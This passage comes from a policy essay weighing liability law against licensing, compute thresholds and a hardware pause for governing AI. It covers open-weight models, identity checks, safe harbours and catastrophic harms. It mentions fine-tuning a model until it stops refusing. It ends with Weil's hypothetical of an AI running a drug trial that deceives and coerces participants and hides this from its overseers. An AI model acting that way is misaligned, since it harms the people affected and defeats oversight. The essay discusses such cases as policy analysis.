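Suppose half of the software company's 1,000 customers connect their agents to the internet and the other half run them on isolated computers. Limits on access cost $20,000 per customer each year and prevent $120,000 of expected harm for each connected customer, but only $5,000 for each isolated one. A regulator that cannot tell the customers apart might order limits for all of them, which would cost $20 million and prevent $62.5 million of harm. If the software company is liable and knows which customers are connected, it will install limits only for those 500, which will cost $10 million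 and prevent $60 million of harm. The net gain is $50 million instead of $42.5 million, so the company's knowledge adds $7.5 million a year.

Contracts extend this effect, because the software company can charge connected customers more and let them decide whether the connection is worth the higher price. A regulator could write a more flexible rule, but it would need to know which exceptions to allow.

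Hayek's argument applies less well to courts than to markets. Prices change daily, but judgments about AI are rare and settlements like the one in *Garcia* reveal very little. Under negligence, the court must also decide which precautions were reasonable, which requires much of the knowledge that a regulator lacks. Strict liability spares the court that decision, as Calabresi intended. Anyone who favours liability for Hayek's reasons should therefore lean towards strict liability.

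Courts are also slow and inconsistent. Derek Mobley's disputed job applications go back to 2017, and in March 2027 the court will still be considering whether his age claim can proceed on behalf of a group. The supplier in the accounting example could collect twice as much from the software company in California as in Texas. Inconsistency does let states see how other states' rules work before adopting them. But a company that sells the same product everywhere may design it for the strictest state, and that state's courts then set the standard for the whole country.

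Some important knowledge is concentrated in a few places. Government scientists with access to secret research may be able to find out whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon, but a company that makes accounting software cannot easily do this for the model it uses. Rozen reports that Senator Maria Cantwell wants experts at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for this danger. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would provide classified tests. Scattered knowledge is a good reason to leave precautions against ordinary accidents to users and deployers, but it does little to support objections to central testing for a few extreme dangers.

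Buterin himself doubts how well decentralised groups deal with harm. In a passage of his 2023 essay that Nielsen quotes, he recalls advising Gitcoin Grants, a scheme that funds public projects according to how many people donate to them. Some of the money went to Twitter influencers whom many donors disliked, so he proposed letting people also pay to reduce a project's funding. Many participants hated the idea. He concluded that handling harmful side effects in a decentralised way is "socially a very hard problem", and that this is why even very democratic organisations often leave such decisions to a central board.

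Courts avoid the mob justice that worried Buterin, because judges hear both sides and have to give reasons. But they do so by giving one judge or jury power over the parties in each dispute. Liability is decentralised in the sense that there are many courts and companies choose their own precautions.

### Thresholds that technology overtakes

Buterin also argues that liability "avoids overfit". In statistics, a model is overfit when it matches past data so closely that it predicts new data badly. The duty to take reasonable care has remained usable in new situations. Learned Hand applied it to a barge that sank in 1944, and a court could apply the same test to an AI agent. A licensing system, by contrast, has to separate the models that need a licence from those that don't. Legislators often set a numerical threshold because developers can check it in advance.

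California's SB 1047 set its threshold at $100 million in training costs, or $10 million for a fine-tuned version. DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million. That figure leaves out experiments before the final training run, but the threshold was also about training costs. Buterin adds that newer models such as OpenAI's o1 shifted spending from training to use, since answering each question takes more computing power. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, has since found that agents can solve harder tasks when they have more computing power at run time. A threshold for training costs does not count that computing power.

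These changes never affected SB 1047 in practice, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Besides requiring safety tests, the bill would have made developers liable if they took too little care, but only for models above the same $100 million threshold. Legislators can therefore overfit a liability law as easily as a licensing law. Buterin's argument works for general rules of care, but not for every statute that lets people sue.

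Later rules count operations instead of dollars. California's SB 53, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill and Obernolte's bill all set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a training run of that size takes about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. Falling chip prices do not change how many operations it takes to train a model, but better training methods do.

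In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic's strongest models may have used more, in which case the 10²⁶ line would still cover them. But the disclosure is serious evidence against relying on that line alone, because a law meant for frontier models would miss several of them.

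IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms, and that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. This makes his position more credible, since a company has little reason to invent an argument for regulating itself more heavily than its rivals.

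Lowering the threshold once may not be enough. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. Legislators would then have to lower the threshold almost tenfold every two years to keep covering the same abilities. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, Congress would have to approve every change. Obernolte's bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. That would help if ordinary models grew past the threshold, but Anthropic's figures suggest that the risk of highly capable models falling below it is at least as great.

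Lowering the threshold would require more developers to ask permission. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only about 3,200 of the same chips for 90 days, which many more companies can afford. Any licensing threshold therefore involves a tradeoff between missing capable models and covering more developers. General liability avoids this tradeoff because it has no threshold, and this is the best part of the overfitting argument.

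Licensing rules can, however, describe the models they cover in words instead of numbers. The 2023 framework refers to "sophisticated general-purpose" models, and the Senate draft would cover those with the most advanced capabilities. Such descriptions last longer but let officials decide whom they cover, which makes regulatory capture more dangerous. Better measurements might help. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Better algorithms improve this measure even if computing power stays the same. But Kaplan points out that it doesn't measure the skills models gain in the next stage, reinforcement learning, where they learn to solve science problems and write code.

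Liability law can also become outdated, as the dispute over whether software is a product shows. A general duty of care adapts better than a fixed threshold, but victims may wait years for a court to adapt it, and some gaps need a new statute.

### A switch without exemptions

A hardware pause also depends on computing power, but it is harder for new methods to make ineffective than a training threshold is, because it restricts both how much AI people can run and how much they can train. If agents do better with more computing power at run time, removing 90 to 99 percent of it weakens existing systems as well as delaying new ones.

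Anthropic's disclosure still counts against such a scheme. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, argues that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters may soon fail, because smaller, unmonitored clusters will be enough to train dangerous models. A simple calculation supports the worry. If the world's hardware were equivalent to 10 million of the chips described above, a 99 percent cut would leave the equivalent of 100,000, enough for three simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations. The remaining hardware would be very hard to combine if it consisted of laptops and games consoles in millions of homes, so the main danger would come from industrial clusters that had escaped the scheme. Buterin accepts that a pause would only gain time, since he expects a laptop in five years to do whatever a supercomputer can do today.

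Buterin argues that the hardware pause resists exemptions better than the alternatives. When officials shut down computers by legal order, they can spare a favoured company or their own armed forces. The definition of catastrophic risk in Obernolte's bill already excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities. Liability has the same weakness, because legislators can grant immunity to anyone. With Buterin's chips, a signature that kept an army's computers running would also keep everyone else's running. A government that wanted an exemption would have to persuade all three bodies to end the pause.

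This protection covers only hardware that contains the chip. Machines built before the scheme would lack it, and a government could order new ones without it. Inspectors would have to find these machines, possibly on sites the government would not let them enter. A legal exemption takes only a sentence in a statute, whereas an exemption from this scheme would require physical evasion that somebody might discover.

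Because the pause has no exemptions, it is also indiscriminate. If a hospital runs its diagnostic software on industrial hardware, that software stops too, and none of the three bodies can make an exception. A licensing authority could let the hospital continue, but it could use the same power to help a company or an army.

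## How liability can still concentrate power

When a court orders a company to pay damages, the company decides how to avoid paying again. It may make its AI safer, but it may also stop publishing its models, watch its customers more closely, turn away small or distant ones, or ask legislators for protection that its rivals can't get. These other responses concentrate control over AI, even though no official has chosen that outcome.

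### When there is no deployer to share the loss

Suppose the accounting firm downloads an open-weight model and runs the agent on its own computers, so no software company is in the chain. The agent breaks into the supplier's system and causes the same $10 million loss. A jury assigns 70 percent of the fault to the firm, which never checked the agent or limited its access, and 30 percent to the developer, which left out the training fix. The firm still owns only $1 million.

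| Rule | User pays | Developer pays | Supplier bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $1 million | $3 million | $6 million |
| Joint and several liability | $1 million | $9 million | nothing |

When a solvent software company stood between the developer and the firm, the developer paid at most $3.375 million for the same share of the fault. Joint liability now costs the developer $9 million, because nobody else can cover what the firm owes. Several liability protects the developer but leaves the supplier with most of its loss.

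A laboratory that sells access to its model can pass such costs on to its customers. If 1,000 firms like this one use the model and their agents commit 20 break-ins a year, joint liability costs the laboratory $180 million a year, or $180,000 per customer. A developer that gives its model away has no customers to charge, so it may keep its next model on its own servers, and anyone who wants to use that model will need the company's consent.

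These figures assume that the developer was careless. Under a negligence rule, a developer that makes the $5 million training fix before release may owe nothing for accidental break-ins. Deliberate misuse is a bigger threat to openness. Someone who wants to attack the supplier can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. A jury may then conclude that no safeguard would have survived and that reasonable care meant not publishing the weights at all. Strict liability also pushes developers to keep their models closed.

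Buterin considers this problem manageable. He sees a high chance that the most powerful models will be closed anyway, and if they are open, he expects deployer liability to do little good or harm. He makes the same argument about developer liability, and adds that anyone who wants an open model to do something its developer disallowed must first fine-tune it, which is at least a "speed-bump".

His prediction has held up so far. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter defending open-weight models. Masnick noted on the news site Techdirt that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three leading laboratories, had not signed it. OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, but Anthropic, which had never released an open-weight model, did not. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, reports that the leading laboratories don't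 publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a stronger one. Companies with such reasons for secrecy would probably keep their models closed even without the threat of lawsuits.

But in his reply, Buterin concedes much of what a supporter of decentralization wants. If the strongest models are closed, a few companies decide who may use them, and weaker open models are the main alternative. Developers of open models still risk liability, because even a model much weaker than the best may be able to break into a supplier's computers.

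Liability could also change who publishes open models. According to the Manhattan Institute, developers who want a model they can alter and run themselves increasingly start with Qwen or DeepSeek, both Chinese. An American judgment is a much greater threat to a developer with American assets than to one in China. If American developers stop publishing and Chinese developers don't, victims will have fewer companies to collect from. The open models still being published may also be more dangerous, since independent tests found the Chinese ones far easier to manipulate into ignoring their safety rules.

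Buterin's "tax" on control is a better answer. A developer that publishes its weights no longer controls what people do with them, so on this principle it should owe less than one that keeps its model on its own servers. Taken literally, though, the principle would let a company reduce its liability by publishing a dangerous model that it could have kept under control. The company fully controlled the decision to publish, and it can't reverse that decision. Courts could judge the developer on that decision alone, by asking what it tested beforehand and whether it tried fine-tuning the model as an attacker would. A developer that hadn't taken enough care would pay its own $3 million but not the firm's unpaid share.

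The supplier would still lose $6 million under this compromise. If a country values open models enough to limit their developers' liability, it would be fairer to compensate such victims from taxes than to leave them with the loss.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive uses commercial activity, rather than control, as its test. It doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If volunteers publish a model and a software company builds it into an agent that it sells, the company is liable for defects in the model and the volunteers are not. The loss falls on a business that chose the model and can raise the agent's price to cover it.

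Not all software given away for free qualifies for the exemption. Software that people pay for with personal data generally counts as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services may not qualify either, and courts will have to decide this once the rules apply. The exemption also requires that anyone be free to use, change and share the software, but some open-weight models have licences that restrict their use. Hobbyists and universities can rely on the exemption more safely than most companies that can afford to train a large model.

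### Who pays for an altered copy

A developer that publishes a model also needs to know how far it is liable for versions that other people make. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, was harsh on this point. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Guide to SB 1047* that a fine-tuned version initially counted as a derivative of the original unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That would take about 9,600 of the chips described earlier, running for 90 days. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing power, so the original developer would have remained responsible for the result.

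The Future of Life Institute's model bill would have a similar effect. It releases the original developer from liability only if the alteration was unforeseeable, and anyone who publishes weights can foresee that people will fine-tune them. The institute argues that frontier developers should pay because they have almost exclusive access to the training data, evaluation results and control mechanisms. That argument is good for a model on a company's own servers but weaker for an open-weight model, because thousands of other people can alter and control their own copies.

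A law could instead treat whoever fine-tunes a model as the developer of the new version. That would protect the original developer but leave some victims with a claim only against someone who is anonymous or can't pay. It would also benefit a developer that had released a model with a dangerous ability, guarded only by refusals that fine-tuning could easily remove.

It seems fairer to divide liability by where the fault came from, as with deployers that fine-tune a model. The original developer would pay for faults present at release, and whoever fine-tuned the model would pay for faults they introduced. If fine-tuning only removed a refusal, the original developer would pay when careful testing would have shown how easily people could remove it and how much harm the model could then do.

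Congress may have to settle this soon. On 2 December 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released draft text of the SAFE AI Act, which would set safety requirements for frontier models, according to Targeted News Service. When they published an outline in November, Jacobs promised civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

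Both powers are awkward to apply to open-weight models. An emergency order can make a laboratory switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall downloaded copies. If penalties covered everything later fine-tuned versions do, a developer that published its weights would take on a risk it could not measure or end. If they covered only the model as released, people could escape the rules with an easy alteration. Congress could avoid both results by judging the original developer on what it did before release and giving separate duties to anyone who publishes a modified version.

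### Identity checks, logs and closed regions

People who run a model on their own computers leave no record with an AI company. Most other people use a model through a company, and if that company must pay for the harm they cause with it, it has a reason to find out more about them.

In the earlier case, one of the software company's 1,000 customers deliberately causes a $10 million loss each year. If the company is liable, it has to recover $10,000 from each customer. If checking everyone's identity and reading their instructions to the agent costs $500 per customer and prevents half of the harm, the company spends $500,000 and saves $5 million. The 999 honest customers lose some privacy, but this costs the company nothing unless they leave.

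Some customers might prefer a rival that charges more and asks fewer questions, but the malicious customer would prefer it too. If he joins 99 honest customers there, the rival must recover $10 million from 100 people, or $100,000 each. Few honest people would pay that, and each one who left would raise the price for the rest. Liability can therefore drive private services off the market even if many customers would pay an extra $10,000 for one.

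Buterin gives such effects as a reason to put liability as close as possible to the final use. He worries about "know your customer" (KYC) checks, the identity checks that banks do, and about companies that lock out large regions of the world. He also fears that companies and governments will secretly work together to restrict people, as he thinks they do when banks close the accounts of customers they consider risky.

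Companies have reacted this way to other laws. In March 2018 Congress passed a law that exposed websites to prosecution and lawsuits over prostitution and sex trafficking. Within days the classified advertising site Craigslist closed its American personal ads, including those of people who only wanted a date, because it thought the law put its other services at risk. Three years later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that prosecutors had used the law's new criminal provision only once.

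When the EU's data protection rules took effect in May 2018, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* blocked European readers. Those rules rely mainly on fines, so laws other than liability can lock people out. Safety regulation can also require identity checks. Zvi notes that SB 1047 would have made operators of computing clusters check the identity of customers above a certain size.

An AI company would make a similar calculation about a small country. If it earns $200,000 a year there and a single judgment could cost it millions, it may withdraw without paying a lawyer to study the local law.

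User liability reduces the pressure for surveillance but doesn't remove it. A victim can sue a user only if it can find him, and the obvious place to look is the company whose service he used. Victims also need the company's logs to prove what an agent did, so legislators who rely on user liability will be tempted to make companies record names and keep logs. The main difference from company liability is that a company that isn't liable has little financial reason to read these records until a court asks for them, while a liable company may save money by reading them every day and turning people away on suspicion.

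Legislators can preserve evidence without encouraging so much surveillance. After a break-in, a log of the computers an agent entered is more useful than a record of its user's private conversations, and it reveals less about the user. Companies could encrypt these logs and open them only under a court order. Legislators could also specify that, for ordinary uses, a company is not negligent merely because it didn't check its customers' identities. Some victims would then never find the person who harmed them, so identity checks remain reasonable for the few capabilities that could do enormous damage.

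### Suppliers that stop selling to small firms

Liability may also favour large companies by cutting small ones off from the supplies they need. The best evidence comes from medical implants. DuPont fought a long legal battle over Teflon jaw implants, each of which contained only a few cents' worth of its material. Afterwards, some large suppliers decided that supplying implant makers wasn't worth the legal risk.

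In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied how this affected inventors further down the chain. They compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical technologies, before and after the suppliers' legal risk rose around 1990. Implant patenting fell by about 36 percent relative to the other technologies, which shows the effect of that risk if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Patenting of the plastics themselves didn't change significantly. The implant makers had lost materials that were hard to replace, in a market that was tiny for the suppliers.

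An AI laboratory could treat a small app company in the same way. Suppose the laboratory makes a profit of $10,000 a year from a start-up that sells software to clinics, and sees a 1 in 500 chance each year that a patient's lawsuit will cost it $10 million. Its expected loss from lawsuits is $20,000 a year, twice its profit, so it will raise its price or stop selling to the start-up. It might then sell software to clinics itself, because it could keep the whole profit and choose the safeguards, and the start-up would lose its business before anyone had sued it.

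The effect is probably smaller for AI than for implants. Implants were a negligible part of DuPont's business, while selling access to models is a large part of a laboratory's. A laboratory is therefore unlikely to stop selling to other businesses, though it might avoid medicine or drop its smallest customers. DuPont could do little to make Teflon safe inside a jaw, but a laboratory can often make its model safer, which is what liability is supposed to achieve. App companies can also switch models more easily than implant makers could switch materials, especially if developers keep publishing open-weight models.

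Legal uncertainty could make the effect larger for AI. The implant lawsuits frightened suppliers away even though the component-supplier doctrine was fairly settled, and its application to general-purpose models is still unsettled. However, Galasso and Luo counted patents, not companies, so their results show that a supplier's legal risk can hold back the businesses it supplies, but not that large firms gained at the expense of small ones.

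Liability can encourage invention too. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that medical device patents fell by about 15 percent when American states limited damages for medical malpractice. A likely reason is that doctors who face smaller claims have less use for devices that make treatment safer. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that among manufacturers, moderate liability costs were associated with more spending on research and very high costs with less. These findings fit Buterin's hope that liable users will create a market for safer AI. They also suggest that heavy, unpredictable liability for suppliers could do more harm than good.

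But user liability can also favour large suppliers. Suppose two companies offer equally good agents to a wealthy accounting firm that must pay for its agent's break-ins, and both promise to cover its losses. One has billions of dollars, and the other is a start-up with $2 million. With a 2 percent yearly chance of a $10 million loss, the first promise is worth $200,000 a year and the second at most $40,000, so the start-up would have to charge $160,000 less to compete. Microsoft made a promise of this kind in 2023, when it agreed to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot assistants. Insurance would narrow the gap if start-ups could buy it at a reasonable price.

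The case for giving small deployers a stronger claim against laboratories therefore has a limit. A laboratory that has to pay for every harm its smallest customers cause, and not just for faults it could have found, has a reason to stop serving them.

### Immunity in exchange for oversight

Companies can also ask legislators to limit their liability in exchange for accepting government oversight. Suppose Congress grants immunity to software companies that pass safety tests costing $5 million a year. A strictly liable company with 1,000 customers that expects to pay $20 million a year in liability would save $15 million by accepting the deal. One with 10 customers that expects to pay only $200,000 would lose $4.8 million, so it would decline, and only small companies would still bear the cost of liability.

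OpenAI's published requests in 2026 were mainly about oversight. The company released a blueprint for federal law on 2 June, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In September it asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and pre-deployment evaluations, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). None of these four measures would protect a company from lawsuits.

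Anthropic circulated a confidential draft bill that would limit the government's power as well as the companies'. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Independent evaluators would examine the labs, and the labs could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws. An Anthropic spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies" that the company had openly supported since June.

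Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill puts the company's business interests ahead of safety and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the bill. A $10 million break-in is far below the draft's threshold, so lawsuits would remain an important check on such harm. Which state laws the bill overrides would therefore matter a great deal to the supplier.

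Treasury Secretary Bessent describes the laboratories' aims more harshly. In September he said they were warning of a 10 percent chance of destroying the world while asking the government for "a liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff*). He refused, and said that the laboratories "can slow down any time they want to". The 10 percent figure resembles a warning from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at no more than 10 percent. Bessent's account is weak evidence that the laboratories asked for immunity, and a researcher's warning is not such a request.

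Bessent is right on the principle, though, because a company that thinks its product could kill everyone has a poor case for escaping responsibility for smaller harms. His remark about slowing down is less convincing, because a laboratory that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for government help with coordination for this reason.

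David Sacks distrusts the laboratories' support for regulation. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he said that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports his fear that models would be held up awaiting approval while China accepted no such limits.

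The charge of capture is strongest when expensive rules come with immunity from lawsuits, as in the $5 million example. It is weaker when small developers are exempt and large ones can still be sued, because the rules then cost the large companies money and give them little protection. Relying on existing liability law, as Sacks and Bessent prefer, avoids a new agency but keeps the kind of legal risk that made suppliers abandon the implant makers.

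Some bills offer immunity on easier terms. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect AI developers from lawsuits if they disclosed their training data and evaluation methods. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* explains that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other learned professionals would remain subject to ordinary malpractice standards. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, user liability works best when users can see how reliable a system is, which gives some support to pairing it with disclosure. But a list of training data doesn't tell a doctor how often a model will be wrong about her patients, so she could have to pay for errors that neither the disclosures nor her own checks could have revealed.

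The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a bill filed in February, would shield developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The shield would end if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

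A small developer can afford to publish two documents, so the Illinois bill would favour large firms less than a requirement to run expensive tests would. But it offers victims very little, because a careless developer that published both documents would owe them nothing for the worst harms. Safe harbours usually involve this tradeoff, since conditions easy enough for small companies to meet also protect companies that have done little to earn it.

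Legislators could reward compliance without granting immunity. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of reasonable care but let the victim show that the situation called for more. A small developer that couldn't afford the official tests could then show in other ways that it took reasonable care.

The Manhattan Institute proposes a different exchange that would spread power. The leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after the models passed independent risk evaluations. Any company with servers could then offer the models, and competition would push prices towards the cost of computing. Victims could still sue, because the protection covers only cooperation between laboratories. But a laboratory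 that might have to pay $9 million for a careless user's break-in would hesitate to accept, so Congress would first need to decide what liability developers bear for open-weight models.

### Federal override of state law

Most US tort law is state law, so Congress could also remove developers' liability by overriding it. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not state laws on their use and deployment. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the federal standards.

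A general duty of care applies to everyone, so it doesn't specifically regulate AI development, and the supplier could probably still sue the laboratory for negligence. Federal law would be more likely to override a state law making AI developers strictly liable. The laboratory might also argue that a verdict against its training methods regulates development just as a statute would. The Supreme Court accepted a related argument in 2008 in *Riegel v. Medtronic*. It held that federal approval of a heart catheter barred a patient's state-law claims, because the federal statute overrode state "requirements", which included a duty to pay damages.

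A single national rule has advantages for small companies, because a start-up may struggle to follow the laws of five states while a large laboratory can hire lawyers in all 50. But overriding state laws also removes the safety of having many lawmakers, since a mistake by Congress would apply everywhere. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor for state laws into a ceiling and be a "generational mistake".

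Later proposals differ on whether federal law should override state AI laws. The September Senate draft would do so, according to Stan. In a letter that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked Congress to set minimum standards and let states go further, and Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling".

Congress could set one national standard for testing and reporting while stating that victims may still claim damages under state law. Start-ups would plan for only one set of tests, though they would still face different courts after an accident. Without that statement, the supplier might spend years in court finding out whether Congress had meant to take away its claim.

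## Catastrophes, armies and other harms that lawsuits reach poorly

Even if Congress leaves every claim for damages in place, courts may be unable to make anyone pay for the worst harms AI could cause. The developer may not have enough money, or there may be nobody left to sue it. The cause may be impossible to trace, or the defendant may be a foreign company or an army.

### Harm beyond a developer's assets

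Suppose a developer worth $500 billion releases a model that has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion a year. But the developer can lose only the $500 billion it has, so its expected liability is $500 million a year. A precaution that cost $1 billion a year and halved the risk would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm a year but save the developer only $250 million, so the developer has no financial reason to take it.

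The poor accounting firm had the same problem, but a richer company or an insurer could cover its shortfall. Here nobody in the chain is rich enough, and insurers are much too small. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil put the largest available policies at around $10 billion. At about $10 million per life, roughly the figure American regulators use, such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths.

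Shavell argued that negligence can work better than strict liability when a defendant cannot pay in full, and Ramakrishnan applies this point to catastrophes. His example is a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The table's last column adds the cost of each safety programme to what the developer would expect to pay under strict liability, given that it can pay at most $5 billion.

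| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, since it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer will choose the basic programme. Under negligence, it will choose the advanced programme if courts require it, because spending $50 million and owing nothing is cheaper than the basic programme's total of $60 million. But if courts require the comprehensive programme, the developer will do better to adopt the basic one and risk a lawsuit. In this example, negligence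 improves on strict liability only if courts require less care than would be best for society.

Liability can also make a developer more reckless after a disaster. A developer that expects to owe more than it owns may take further risks to try to earn enough to survive, because its owners have nothing left to lose. Ramakrishnan fears that an AI company in this position would race even faster to build more powerful systems.

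### Harm with no plaintiff or no traceable cause

Nobody can sue after human extinction, or after a disaster that stops the courts from working. The people who run the developer would suffer too, but their own loss is tiny compared with everyone else's. Weil imagined a company with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. At $10 million for each of 8 billion lives, the expected loss is $80 billion. That exceeds the expected profit of $50 billion, but the company might still find the bet attractive.

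Other harms can leave millions of people worse off without giving any of them a legal claim, because none has suffered an injury that a court would recognise. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives election interference and political disinformation as examples.

A victim with a good claim may also be unable to find out whose model caused the harm. If someone attacks a power grid with an open-weight model, the attack may leave no evidence of which model it was, whereas a model run on a company's own servers leaves logs. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a reason to publish their weights, even though publishing is riskier. Courts have sometimes helped victims who couldn't identify who had harmed them. In 1980 the California Supreme Court let women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, sue its manufacturers, each for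 a share of the damages based on its sales. But those manufacturers had all sold the same drug, while AI models differ greatly in how much they help an attacker, and nobody counts all the copies of an open-weight model.

Some developers contribute to harm too indirectly for a court to hold them liable. Weil imagines that Meta publishes an open model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and begin to catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that causes harm. A court would be very unlikely to make Meta pay, even though Meta contributed to the harm. Weil concedes that this may justify some direct regulation of open models.

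Foreign developers are easier to identify but may have no assets a court can seize. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but he doubts it is feasible. A country could instead require foreign developers to deposit money or buy insurance before selling there. That would work for paid services, but not for models that people download for free from abroad.

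### Armies

Buterin thinks armies are the most likely source of a disaster involving superintelligent AI. He sees in their biosecurity record over the past half-century a willingness to do frightening things and a tendency to make mistakes, and he also cites the growing use of AI in Ukraine and Gaza. These are reasons to worry about armies, but they don't show that armies are more likely than companies to lose control of an AI system. The break-ins disclosed in 2026 came from companies' tests, but armies may have had similar accidents and kept them secret, so the disclosed cases are weak evidence of which is more likely to lose control.

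Buterin has a stronger case when he says that liability does not reach "above-the-law" actors. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence, but it excludes claims that arise abroad, claims from wartime combat, and claims over many decisions that involve policy judgment. It also rules out punitive damages. In a 1972 case about damage from a military aircraft's sonic boom, the Supreme Court held that the Act does not allow strict liability either.

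Some of this protection extends to companies. Since 1988, military contractors have had a defence against claims over a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A laboratory that builds a model to an army's specifications might qualify, but it would have a weaker case if it sold the army the same model it sells to everyone else.

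Even when a victim wins a lawsuit against a government, taxpayers pay the damages, so the officers who took the risk have little financial reason to be more careful. Stricter liability for companies could make matters worse by giving governments a reason to move dangerous research into their own laboratories.

Licensing does not solve this problem either. Buterin expects armies to be exempt, and the exemption would also cover companies that work closely with them. Weil accepts that liability would start to break down if a government nationalised AI, but notes that most administrative regulation would too. Only the hardware pause would cover armies, at least in theory. Armies are therefore a reason to want treaties and legislative oversight, whichever rules apply to companies.

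Foreign armies and intelligence services may steal a model even if its developer has tried to protect it. Weil doubts that companies can defend themselves against attackers with a state's resources, however much liability they face. He would supplement liability with security rules and direct government help.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's main remedy for harm that would exceed a developer's assets is to make the developer pay for the risk in advance. He would have courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes.

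He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, a total of $10 million. The jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

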